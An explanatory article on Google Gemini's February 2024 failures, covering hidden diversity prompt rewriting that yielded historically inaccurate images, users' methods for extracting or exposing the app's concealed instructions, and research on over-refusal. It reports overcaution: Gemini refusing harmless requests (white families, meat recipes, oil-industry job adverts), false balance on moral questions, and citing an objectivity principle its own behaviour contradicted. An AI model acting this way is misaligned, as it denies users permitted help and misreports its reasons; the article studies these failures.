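# Google Gemini's image and text failures of February 2024, and what they show about applying a principle against its purpose

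## What did Gemini do in February 2024?

For about three weeks in February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini generated pictures of people, and some of the pictures had obvious historical errors. Users who asked for a German soldier of 1943 received Black and Asian people in German uniform. Others received Vikings, popes and American Founding Fathers of several races. The app also refused some harmless requests, and when a user asked whether Adolf Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, it did not choose. Google apologised, stopped the app from generating pictures of people, and said it had tuned the app to show a range of people without accounting for cases where a range would be wrong.

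That adjustment had an ordinary aim. Google had users all over the world and did not want every picture of a footballer or a dog-walker to show the same sort of person. The way developers instruct AI systems explains how this aim led to such pictures, but following the explanation takes some knowledge of what the app was and what it produced.

### How the app made a picture

Google launched the Gemini chatbot in 2023 under the name Bard. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced the new name on 8 February 2024, along with a version for phones. "Gemini" was also Google's name for the family of language models that write the chatbot's answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it.

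Gemini's pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate model made by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as Tom's Guide's *Forget ChatGPT and DALL-E* explained when the feature came out. Imagen 2 is a text-to-image model, which means it produces pictures from written descriptions.

Users of the app interacted only with the chatbot. They typed a prompt, the text a person gives an AI system as a request, such as "create an image of a dog riding a surfboard", the example in Google's launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*. The chatbot sent a description to the image model and put the resulting pictures in the conversation. That description could differ from what the user typed. *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that the chatbot rewrote users' prompts to make the images more diverse, and that OpenAI's rival chatbot, ChatGPT,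 had already done the same with its own image model. This step is usually called prompt rewriting.

Developers have other ways to steer a chatbot that the user does not normally see. They can write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the chatbot reads before the user's request, or they can train the model further after its main training. Hsiao mentioned that Google had refined its most capable Gemini model through further training with human feedback. "Tuning" can cover both methods, since it means any adjustment of a system's behaviour after the main training. Google used the word to explain what had gone wrong with the pictures, but its first statements did not specify whether it meant training, written instructions or both.

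### From the launch to Pichai's memo

Google added image generation to Bard on 1 February 2024, the date on *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024), a regional version of its launch announcement. It renamed the app Gemini a week later.

Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024), an entry in an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, traces the complaints back to 9 February. On that day a user of the forum Reddit posted the result of asking for "a blonde-haired, blue-eyed, Scandinavian woman". The woman in the picture was not white. The matter stayed on a few forums until the evening of Monday 19 February, when Debarghya Das, an engineer who had once worked at Google, wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. He attached the app's pictures of an Australian, an American, a British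 and a German woman, most of them women of colour. (One news report placed his post in the week before, but the screenshot carries the date.)

On 20 February Frank J. Fleming, another X user, proposed a game of trying to make Gemini draw a Caucasian man, and posted its result for "a pope". Posts from the same day showed its images of a couple in 1820 Germany and a famous 17th-century physicist, both historically implausible. By the morning of 21 February, users had also posted its images of the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Musk, who owns X and has his own AI company, shared such posts with his followers, as did the psychologist Jordan Peterson.

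Google answered that Wednesday, 21 February, as Washington Examiner's *Google apologizes for AI bot generating inaccurate images of ‘diverse’ historical figures* confirms. Jack Krawczyk, the senior director responsible for Gemini as a product, gave the first defence in a post on X, which VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's wokeness sparks debate over AI censorship* printed in full. He admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised to fix them immediately, but he kept the policy. He wrote that Google designed its image tools to reflect its users around the world and would go on doing so for open-ended prompts ("images of a person walking a dog are universal!"). He conceded that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and said Google would tune the system further to accommodate that nuance. He called this a normal part of alignment, the work of getting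 an AI system to behave as its makers intend.

Google then posted a shorter statement on its own account, calling a wide range of people "generally a good thing because people around the world use it" and adding that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* attributes the same sentences to Krawczyk, so the company had evidently settled on a common message. The shorter statement omits his distinction between open-ended and historical prompts, which was the more informative part.

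Google kept to that position for less than a day. On the morning of Thursday 22 February it announced a pause in a post, which *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reproduced. Some reports said the whole image feature was paused, but Google's wording covered only images of people. On Friday 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) named two faults: Gemini failed to allow for cases that should not show a range of people, and it became too cautious over time.

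A second controversy, over text, began on Sunday 25 February, when the pollster Nate Silver posted Gemini's answer about Musk and Hitler (BGR, *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, 2024). On the 26th Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said he hoped to have pictures of people back in the "next couple of weeks" (Daily Maverick, 2024). On the evening of Tuesday the 27th Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a memo about both the images and the text. He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and promised structural changes. Albergotti (2024) published the memo in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*.

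### What the pictures showed

Krawczyk's division between historical and open-ended prompts is a good way to sort the images, because only some of them can be called inaccurate. A picture of a German soldier in 1943 can be inaccurate because the German army of that year really existed. The prompt "an American woman" doesn't refer to a particular person, so pictures of four different women can only be a better or worse choice of examples.

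The soldier is the best documented case. According to The New York Times' *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, Gemini refused a user's request for a German soldier in 1943. When he then asked for "a 1943 German Solidier", misspelled, it produced several pictures of people of colour in German uniform. The newspaper exchanged messages with him, though he would not give his full name. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, in The Verge, reports a similar result from another user. The desktop version refused the request, but a colleague's phone app fulfilled it with what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. The Week's *Artificial history* also mentions an occasional white man among the results. The app was mixing the soldiers' races rather than leaving white people out altogether.

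The record for the Founding Fathers is less consistent. The Washington Post described a widely shared post in which the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. But when Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers" as a group on 21 February, nearly all the men in the results were white, and some faintly resembled Thomas Jefferson. A test for The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge the existence* (2024) produced several white men and one man of colour, with a caption about "a diverse group of individuals". The results may have differed because of whether the prompt asked for one man or the whole group. Or Google may already have been making repairs, since VentureBeat noted that users saw results improve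 while the argument was still going on. However, according to the post that Morris quoted, one user asked Gemini for more historically accurate Founding Fathers and got less accurate ones.

Robertson also asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got four figures, apparently three women of colour and an Asian American man, with a caption that described them as diverse. No woman served in the Senate until 1922. Robertson objected to the factual error, and also to the way a picture like this hides the discrimination that kept such people out. The pictures of soldiers are open to a related objection, because they show people the Nazis considered inferior serving in the Nazi army.

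History only partly determines what other prompts should produce. "A Viking" names a historical group but no individual, and the viral post showed a non-white man and a Black woman. The Washington Post pointed out that Viking trade routes reached Turkey and North Africa, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Britain in the Viking period. One non-white figure in a large crowd would be defensible, but a small set with no typical Viking gives a false idea of the group.

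"A pope" is looser still, because it leaves the century open and could even mean a future pope. The app drew an Indian woman and a Black man. The man is easy to defend, since several of the cardinals whom observers then thought likely to succeed Pope Francis were Black Africans, but the Catholic Church does not allow women to become pope, a rule the prompt did not mention. Although the King of England is one easily identified person, a request for him produced a similar mix, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*: a middle-aged white man, a drawing of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man.

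The image of Google's founders was more clearly wrong. Larry Page and Sergey Brin are white, and the app drew two Asian men, The Week reported. Google had said at the launch that it applied filters to avoid pictures of named people. The request may have got through because "the founders of Google" identifies two people without naming them. Gemini refused a similar prompt for the founders of the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor. But its reply, which Know Your Meme preserves, instead offered a description of eight people of various ethnicities with a balance of men and women, in line with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The visible prompt had not mentioned ethnicity or gender.

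Das's requests for women from four countries were open, and Robertson thought the complaint much weaker for open requests. Women of colour live in all four countries, and when Robertson asked for "an American woman", two of the women in the results looked white. The Reddit user who asked for a Scandinavian woman had a stronger complaint, because the app overrode a description of hair, eyes and origin that it could have followed without any knowledge of history.

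### How far the evidence reaches

Nearly all of this account rests on screenshots that users chose to post. Associated Press (2024) reported on 23 February that it could not independently verify which prompts had produced the best-known pictures, including those of the soldiers and of a Black woman as a Founding Father. A screenshot can leave out the earlier part of a conversation, in which the user might have asked for exactly such a picture. People were also looking for failures, and had little reason to post ordinary results such as a picture of a white engineer. Fleming had made a game of finding failures, and Robertson observed that most, though not all, of the promotion came from right-wing figures hostile to Google.

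Shortly before Google blocked the feature, a reporter for The Washington Post tried six everyday subjects, including a teacher, an engineer, a gay couple and a handsome man. Gemini produced pictures of white people for these prompts, and the newspaper said it was unclear how widespread the problem had been. This is good evidence against the claim that Gemini could not or would not draw white people. But it doesn't show how Gemini handled soldiers and Vikings, because all six prompts were modern and open-ended, and Google may already have changed something.

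Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* stated that the magazine could not replicate the users' findings. This is weak evidence against those findings, because the one test the article describes took place on Thursday morning, when the app was already answering every such request with a notice about the pause. The article's observation that users' experiences varied widely is more reliable. That is expected, since Gemini gives different answers to the same prompt on different tries, and Das had warned his readers about it. "Your mileage may vary!" he wrote, adding that Google was probably running experiments all the time.

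The pictures were almost certainly real, since Robertson's colleague reproduced the problem and Krawczyk, Raghavan and Pichai admitted it. How often an ordinary user would have seen one is unknown. Google was best placed to work out a rate, but none of the three gave one. None of these newsrooms reported giving Gemini the same prompt a hundred times and counting the results, and nobody outside Google could do so after 22 February.

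## How does an instruction to show a range of people produce a Black Nazi soldier?

A text-to-image model that receives no guidance about people tends to draw the same kind of person repeatedly. It learns from a huge number of captioned pictures, and for a word such as "doctor" it leans towards what those pictures most often show. Someone who asks for a doctor ten times gets ten images close to the most typical doctor in the data, rather than a random sample of the world's doctors. Developers wrote diversity instructions, which tell a system to vary the ethnicity or gender of the people in its images, to correct this tendency. Gemini's Black soldiers in German uniform were a side effect of that correction.

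### What image models draw by default

The training pictures come mostly from the web. The Washington Post noted that the usual collections cover mainly the United States and Europe, and researchers at Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described them as mostly English-language and often stereotyped. This could heavily skew what a model drew. The Australian Academy of the Humanities cited a study in which OpenAI's 2022 image model, DALL-E 2, drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" and "director".

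The default follows whatever stereotype goes with the words in the prompt, so it isn't always white. When The Washington Post asked Stable Diffusion XL, an open-source image model, for a person receiving social services, it drew only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned. In the American survey data the newspaper used for comparison, 63% of food stamp recipients were white and 27% were Black.

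Newer models still have strong defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that specify only a human being, such as "a person" and "someone". Each model generated 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200. A face-analysis program classed 95.9% of the people in Google's images and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. It classed no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

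Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. The share of men in OpenAI's pictures ranged from 99.2% for the prompt "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone". Balestrio treated the program's labels as consistent estimates rather than as the truth about each face. A separate measurement of skin tone showed more range in Google's pictures than the racial labels suggest. The test used the companies' developer interfaces, so it doesn't show what a chatbot with its own instructions would have drawn.

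### How prompt rewriting works

Developers could address the problem in the training data by collecting better pictures. Adobe paid photographers to shoot thousands of them for its Firefly model, according to Platformer. But filtering billions of captioned images or training a model further is slow and expensive, and changing the words that the image model receives costs far less.

The instruction produces such an image through prompt rewriting, in which a language model uses the user's prompt and any instructions from the developer to write one longer prompt for the image model. The longer prompt doesn't mark which words came from the user and which the language model added.

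A short prompt leaves nearly every detail of an image unspecified, and this rewriting step fills them in. Most of what it adds has nothing to do with race. Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 and reported the results in *Rendering misrepresentation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. When they typed "generate a banana", the system expanded this into several lines specifying a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background and describing its colour, curve and texture.

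Google offers developers a similar prompt rewriter, which is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, the successors to Gemini's 2024 image model. In an example on Google Cloud, a user asks for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes. The tool writes a separate prompt for each, with a tuxedo in one and a "dapper suit" in the other. A rewriter like this can vary a person's ethnicity between images in the same way.

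OpenAI had begun adding such terms in July 2022, with DALL-E 2. Its announcement, reproduced in McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, said the technique applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. According to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), the system inserted words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" without showing them to the user. A request for a firefighter could therefore reach the image model as a request for a female firefighter. Some early results were awkward, but OpenAI was then a fairly small company and they attracted less attention than Gemini's.

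With DALL-E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite users' text for the image model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, the rewriting was meant to improve results and enforce rules such as the removal of public figures' names. People in the images from an early trial had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe more diverse people.

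The adjustment worked unevenly. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people". When they asked for "rich people", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity, and the ten images they collected showed little of it. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition. That inference rests on a handful of prompts, but they could read the rewritten text, which is better evidence than the pictures alone.

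The word "diverse" had little effect even when it appeared. Slightly fewer than half of 20 images of "a group of rich people" showed a mix of skin tones, and few of the people in them looked Asian. For "a successful person", Baum and Villasenor got 20 young white men in Western business clothes. The expanded prompts specified tailored suits and office towers but not ethnicity, gender or age, so those must have come from the image model's defaults. A vague word like "diverse" leaves those defaults to determine who appears, while naming a particular ethnic group largely overrides them.

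Meta and Adobe also intervened. Ars Technica noticed a similar insertion in Meta's image generator, Imagine with Meta AI, in December 2023, and the tool later drew criticism for its own images of racially diverse Founding Fathers. McKay reported that Adobe instead used the location in a user's profile to choose ethnicities common in that region, unless the prompt specified an ethnicity. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a new image generator built into ChatGPT, which removed the hand-off to a separate DALL-E model.

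### What Gemini added to the prompt

Google did not publish Gemini's instructions for images, and it declined to answer The Washington Post's questions about them. Outsiders learned about them from users who got the app to reveal something, from the pictures, and from unnamed employees.

Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, found the first clue about two weeks before Google's pause, when few people were complaining. He posted a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini output the instructions it followed when generating images. McKay reported that Gostev concluded the system explicitly added different ethnicities to users' prompts, and that he thought this overcompensated for bias in the training data. The timing helps his case because the scandal had not yet happened, so he was not trying to explain it.

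During the scandal, users circulated what they took to be the instruction, and one claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe how the system worked. Ars Technica found that description consistent with how system prompts generally operate, and reported that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary" before passing a prompt on. But Google has not published the original, so nobody outside the company can check the circulated wording. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is also weak evidence, since a language model can produce plausible instructions that nobody gave it.

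The images provided a check that didn't depend on the chatbot's account. Some users ended a prompt with the unfinished phrase "with a sign that says". In one reported case, a user asked for a historically accurate medieval English king with such a sign, and the sign in the image read "black african", words the user hadn't typed. If the system had added those words to the end of the prompt, the image model would have drawn them as the sign's text, and it is hard to think of another way they could have got there.

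Gemini's captions also support this explanation. When someone asked for a soldier from Oliver Cromwell's army, the English parliamentary force of the 1640s, the app offered "diverse soldiers". Know Your Meme preserves that caption and a similar one for American revolutionaries. But the captions were not a reliable sign, because the one for the couple in 1820 Germany only repeated the user's words, although the user who posted the pictures described the couple as Native American and Indian.

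A small experiment suggests that the trouble arose before the prompt reached the image model. A reporter for Tom's Guide asked ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2, for people from medieval England, and the results matched the historical record (*Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, 2024). The reporter did not publish a count, and ImageFX may have had its own instructions, but Imagen 2 could evidently draw medieval English people correctly when the request came through a different product.

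The most detailed description of the design is in Solana's article *Google's Culture of Fear*, which is based on interviews with unnamed employees and openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. In this account, the chatbot sent requests for pictures to a smaller language model used only to rewrite prompts. Google had trained that model on examples generated by another language model, which had been given a "preamble" about diversity several pages long. A request for an auto mechanic could become several descriptions: an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench, a Native American in a hard hat. The image model then screened the prompts for subjects such as self-harm, children and real people, drew the pictures, and screened them again. None of the checks Solana lists concerned history.

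If this is right, the diversity instruction took effect partly through training, and engineers could not have removed its effect just by deleting a sentence from a system prompt. Gostev's finding suggests that a written instruction was also applied when users made requests. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same system, but no public document establishes whether they do.

Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team before becoming chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested two mechanisms to The Washington Post. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts without showing users, perhaps at random and perhaps several at a time, so that a request for a "portrait of a chef" became a request for a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might have been ranking finished images. The system could generate ten, estimate the skin tone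 in each, and rank those showing darker-skinned people higher, making them the most likely to be among the four shown to the user.

Adding terms to the prompt explains the evidence better than ranking does. Ranking can only promote pictures that the image model has already made, so if Imagen 2 drew ten white soldiers, there would be no Black soldier to promote. Ranking also doesn't explain the words on the king's sign. Google could have used both methods, but rewriting prompts would have been enough to produce these images.

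A user asked for an image of a German soldier of 1943. The rewriter added an ethnic term to the prompt, and the image model accurately drew what the altered prompt described, a Black German soldier of 1943.

### Four soldiers and four doctors

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a rule goes wrong. Suppose a developer's rule adds an ethnic term to 80% of images, picking it at random with equal odds from five groups, one of which is white. Suppose also that every image without an added term comes out white, which slightly exaggerates the defaults researchers have measured. Pruna AI's *Addressing biases in models*, a guide to working with image models, suggests this kind of random selection, with ethnicities and other traits picked from balanced lists.

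Under the invented rule, an image can show a white person for either of two reasons. In 20% of cases the rule adds nothing and the default applies. In the other 80% the rule adds a term, and one time in five that term is "white", which accounts for another 16%. The probability that any one image shows a white person is therefore

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.36.

Now a user asks for a German soldier of 1943 and gets four images. To keep the sum simple, count only a white soldier as correct. If the rule picks terms separately for each image, the probability that all four are correct is

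0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.017.

So about 98% of sets contain at least one error, and the average set has between two and three wrong soldiers. About one set in six has no white soldier, so a user who tried six times could expect to see one such set, and it would be the one most likely to be posted on social media. These figures are invented, so they can't be used to estimate Google's real rate, but they do show that a rule could produce both the mixed sets that journalists saw and the all-non-white sets that spread on X without excluding white people.

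The rewriter in Solana's account would have been even less accurate. If it deliberately described a different ethnic group in each of four images, each set could contain at most one white soldier, so every set would be wrong.

The same rule works well for "a doctor". It raises the share of four-picture sets with at least one doctor who isn't white from zero to 98%, without making any of the pictures inaccurate. As Platformer pointed out, a chatbot also often doesn't know who is using it or what sort of person they expect to see, so showing a range makes it more likely that one picture will suit them.

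A developer might keep the rule but apply it less often. If the rule adds a term to 40% of images instead of 80%, the chance of at least one wrong soldier in a set of four falls to 79%. At 10%, it is still 28%. To bring it below 5%, the developer would have to add terms to fewer than 2% of images, and then at least 95% of the sets of doctors would be entirely white again. Because the rule handles both prompts identically, the chance of a useful variation among the doctors is always the same as the chance of an error among the soldiers.

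### The missing condition

The rule needs a condition to distinguish the soldier from the doctor. Before adding anything, the system has to check whether the request already determines who should appear.

A request can limit the choice of race by naming a group. "A white veterinarian" leaves no choice, and "a blonde-haired, blue-eyed, Scandinavian woman" leaves very little. A request can also limit the choice by naming a time and place, as "a 1943 German soldier" and "a US senator from the 1800s" do. Google later said that showing a range of people would be wrong for both kinds of request.

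OpenAI's 2022 condition covers only some of these requests. The rule didn't apply when a prompt specified race or gender, and a program can do much of that checking by looking for certain words. "A 1943 German soldier" contains no word for race or gender, so under that condition the system would have treated it like "firefighter". The restriction on who should appear comes from facts about the German army that the prompt doesn't state.

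Gemini's language model had probably absorbed those facts in training. If the user had asked the chatbot who served in the German army, it might well have given a sensible answer. But a model can follow an instruction to add variety without using that knowledge. Even an explicit request for historical accuracy could fail to make Gemini use it. Ars Technica published images of implausible kings that Gemini had made for the prompt "Paint me a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king."

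Tom's Guide suggested that Google had probably meant its filter for pictures of people doing everyday things but had somehow applied it to every picture of a person. An article in TIME blamed earlier failures in planning. It argued that systems go wrong when an organisation treats all uses as the same, and that the people best at foreseeing different uses often have less influence than engineers. The article offered this as a guess about Google. The guess is plausible, because a developer who tested the rule on just doctors, chefs and dog-walkers would have seen only improvement.

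Even if the system checked for historical context, some prompts would only partly determine who should appear in the picture. Baum and Villasenor gave the examples of a street scene in Reykjavik and one in Tokyo. Neither prompt names an ethnic group or a date, but a realistic picture should roughly reflect the people who live in each city. A rule that adds ethnic terms evenly would get both scenes wrong. Adding no terms would also get them wrong if the image model then drew everyone alike, since neither city contains only one kind of person. The system would need a rough idea of each city's ethnic makeup.

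## Why did Gemini refuse harmless requests and avoid easy moral comparisons?

Prompt rewriting can change who appears in a picture, but it doesn't stop an app from drawing one, so it doesn't explain Gemini's refusals. Raghavan wrote that the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and had wrongly treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. He didn't say which prompts, but users and reporters had collected many examples.

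### Requests for white people

In the best-known example, Gemini would draw "a glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The comparison is slightly unfair, because "Chinese" and "South African" are nationalities and "white" is a race. Gemini might have been avoiding either white people or racial labels. A request for a Norwegian couple would have helped to show which.

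Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* describes a better-matched test, in which reporters gave four chatbots the same requests about white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Gemini drew a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic family but refused to draw a white one, citing a policy against images that could perpetuate stereotypes or be used as deepfakes. It refused all four requests for a picture of one person, but offered pictures celebrating the "diversity and achievement" of every group except white people.

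Gemini was sometimes stricter with requests for white people than with requests for other racial groups. One user reported that it objected to his request for "happy white people" but then drew "happy black people", and the family test also suggests a difference. Gemini didn't always treat the groups differently, however. When The Daily Dot asked for a white person and then a Black person, it refused both requests.

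Other companies' chatbots had this problem too. When the Fox reporters asked Meta's chatbot for an image of a white person, it replied that it could not generate images at all, then drew people of the other three races. It did draw a white family, which Gemini had refused to do. Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT drew people and families of all four groups, but both had trouble when the reporters asked for images celebrating white people's achievements. ChatGPT responded with planets, books and a large strand of DNA, but no people.

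Some refusals involved no racial label. Engadget asked for popes through the ages and got people of colour, and when it asked for historically accurate pictures, Gemini refused to draw anything. In his New York Times column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, Douthat (2024) mentions users who asked for a Norman Rockwell image and received a lecture on "harmful stereotypes", though Rockwell painted affectionate scenes of small-town American life.

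### The text answers

After Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, attention moved to its written answers. Most of it went to a question from Nate Silver: "Who negatively impacted society more, Elon tweeting memes or Hitler?" In the reply, which BGR printed, Gemini wrote that it was "not possible to say", mentioned both the criticism of Musk's tweets and the millions of deaths Hitler caused, and left the judgment to each individual.

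Silver was repeating another user's experiment, and wrote "I was able to replicate this!" in a post that the technology business newsletter Stratechery reproduced. Others got similar answers. Google had evidently changed something by early March, when Business Insider tried the same prompt. Nolan reported in *Sergey Brin Says Google 'Definitely Messed Up'* that Gemini now called it "inaccurate and grossly inappropriate" to compare the two men. The new reply is firmer, but the quoted part still doesn't answer the question.

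Similar answers had been circulating since Friday 23 February. That day Sean Davis, who runs the conservative website The Federalist, asked Gemini whether Stalin or Libs of TikTok, a conservative social media account, had caused more harm. Gemini called this "a very complex issue". Fox News asked the same question on Saturday and got much the same reply.

Also on Friday, the conservative commentator Frank McCormick asked Gemini whether paedophilia was wrong. Gemini replied that the question was "multifaceted" and needed more than a yes or no, then distinguished an attraction, which people do not choose, from acting on it. Fox News tried the question twice. The first reply described a mental health condition and made no moral judgement. The second began by declining to answer, but then called paedophilia "never right".

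This answer is easier to defend than the one about Hitler, and not every critic of Gemini objected to it. Someone who is attracted to children but never acts on it has not abused a child, and Gemini's point that stigma can discourage such people from seeking help is reasonable. The main problem was the order of the points. Most people who ask the question are thinking of child abuse, and the answer to that is yes. Gemini could have put this in its first sentence and the distinction between attraction and abuse in its second.

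Another user asked whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini began with a flat no, then called the question "a complex one" with no easy answer and started to list considerations, according to Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner*, which quotes more of the reply than most reports. Kleinman's BBC article *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* reports that Jenner herself said she would accept being misgendered in those circumstances. A US executive order on AI later repeated the example.

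According to Douthat, Tim Carney of the Washington Examiner found that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. It also refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, but described cannibalism as morally complex. Stratechery listed refusals to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels and help sell a goldfish. NDTV's *Gemini AI's Stance On Elon Musk And Hitler Shocks Internet* (2024) also reports a refusal to write a job advert for an oil and gas company.

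Fewer people retested these requests. When one user repeated Carney's request about large families some days later, Gemini did argue for having one, but weakly and with a warning about the environment. It was still refusing to recommend meat on 27 February.

Google commented on two of the text answers. It told Fox News that the paedophilia reply was "appalling and inappropriate" and that an update would stop Gemini from showing it. NDTV included the "appalling" comment in its story about Hitler and Musk, but Fox News, which received the statement, ties it to the paedophilia reply. Google conceded that the Stalin response "got it wrong" and added that Gemini might not always be reliable. The company used its strongest words about the most defensible of these answers. Neither statement explained why Gemini gave the answers.

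Raghavan's published explanation explains only the image failures. On text, he warns only in general terms that Gemini may be unreliable about current events and "hot-button topics". Pichai acknowledged the text answers in a memo to staff but gave no cause. We can therefore only infer that the excessive caution Raghavan described also affected Gemini's writing. This is plausible because Gemini cited harm or ethics when refusing both image and text requests where there was little of either at stake, and research on other chatbots shows how this can happen.

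### How a harmless request sets off a refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers had a test for it before Google launched Gemini's image feature. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to gut a fish, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It also has 200 questions that a chatbot should refuse, to catch models that agree to everything.

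Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions that named a safe setting. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it identified the setting as a game but still declined to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life".

Röttger and colleagues attributed such behaviour to "lexical overfitting", in which a model becomes too sensitive to particular words. If nearly every training example containing the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse requests because they contain that word, even when they are harmless.

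A written instruction can have a similar effect without further training. A model from the French company Mistral fully refused 2 of the 250 safe questions when it had no system prompt, and 24 when it had one meant to act as a guardrail. Without the prompt, the model complied with even the most unsafe requests. The prompt made it more cautious with those, but also with harmless ones. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals to 14%.

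A request for a picture of a white family could trigger a refusal in the same way. Racist propaganda often focuses on white families and white people, so Gemini, which Google had trained to avoid racist content, might have learned to treat the word "white" as a sign of such content. That would explain why Gemini's refusals cited stereotypes when the requests contained none, and why "white" led to more refusals than "Chinese".

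One of Gemini's replies to Fox suggests another cause of the refusals. When it hesitated to celebrate white people's achievements, it replied that the media had historically favoured white people and that focusing on them risked "perpetuating that imbalance". This is close to the usual argument for a diversity instruction, but Gemini gave it as a reason to refuse. Google may have trained the model to treat pictures of only white people as a fault to correct, and the model may then have treated requests for such pictures as requests to produce that fault. Nobody outside Google can tell which explanation is right.

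Newer research also suggests that particular words can matter more than meaning. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots with neutral prompts about social groups in English and Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race and ethnicity made up 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". If the meaning of the prompts had triggered these refusals, GPT-5.2 should have refused some in Swahili too. Google's Gemini refused none in either language.

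### Balance where there is nothing to balance

Gemini answered Silver's question about Hitler but treated the two sides as evenly matched, a fault known as false balance. Developers have a good reason to want balance on questions such as abortion or taxation, because people of every political view use the same chatbot and most of them would not want it to push them towards one side. But guidance to stay neutral on contested questions works only if the chatbot can tell which questions are contested.

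In its answer about Hitler, Gemini mentioned the millions of deaths, which are enough to answer the question, but treated them as comparable to complaints about insensitive tweets. As with the German soldier of 1943, the system had the relevant information but seems not to have used it to decide whether the guidance applied.

The wording of the other answers supports this reading. Gemini called the questions about Stalin and Jenner "complex", with no easy answer, and the one about paedophilia "multifaceted". These questions have little in common except that each asks for a moral verdict, so Gemini seems to have had a stock response to that kind of question. A handful of screenshots can't prove this, but answers specific to each subject would be unlikely to have such similar wording.

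The reply about Jenner adds a different fault to this stock response by opening with "no", which treats the rule against misgendering as absolute. The rule makes sense in ordinary conversation, because breaking it hurts someone and achieves nothing. But in the user's scenario, following it would lead to a nuclear war that might well kill Jenner too.

### Why a one-sided refusal takes a side

A chatbot can stay out of an argument by refusing to help either side, but refusing only one side favors the other. In the clearest example, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Gemini, Google's AI, tells very familiar lies*, Gemini declined to praise Ross Douthat's columns against abortion, saying that it was "programmed to be objective" and that praising one viewpoint on such a contentious issue would violate this principle. It then praised Michelle Goldberg's columns on abortion for their "clarity,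 compassion, and unwavering defense of reproductive rights".

If a hundred people made each request and Gemini responded the same way every time, it would produce a hundred pieces of praise for Goldberg and none for Douthat. An open instruction to favour abortion rights would have the same result. The only difference is that the principle Gemini cited would lead the people who asked about Douthat to think that everyone else was refused too.

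The Examiner's column called this explanation a lie, but to lie, Gemini would have had to know its real reason and conceal it. It probably produced each answer separately and attached a respectable principle to a refusal that had some other cause. Either way, a user who makes only one of the two requests has no way to discover that the principle is false.

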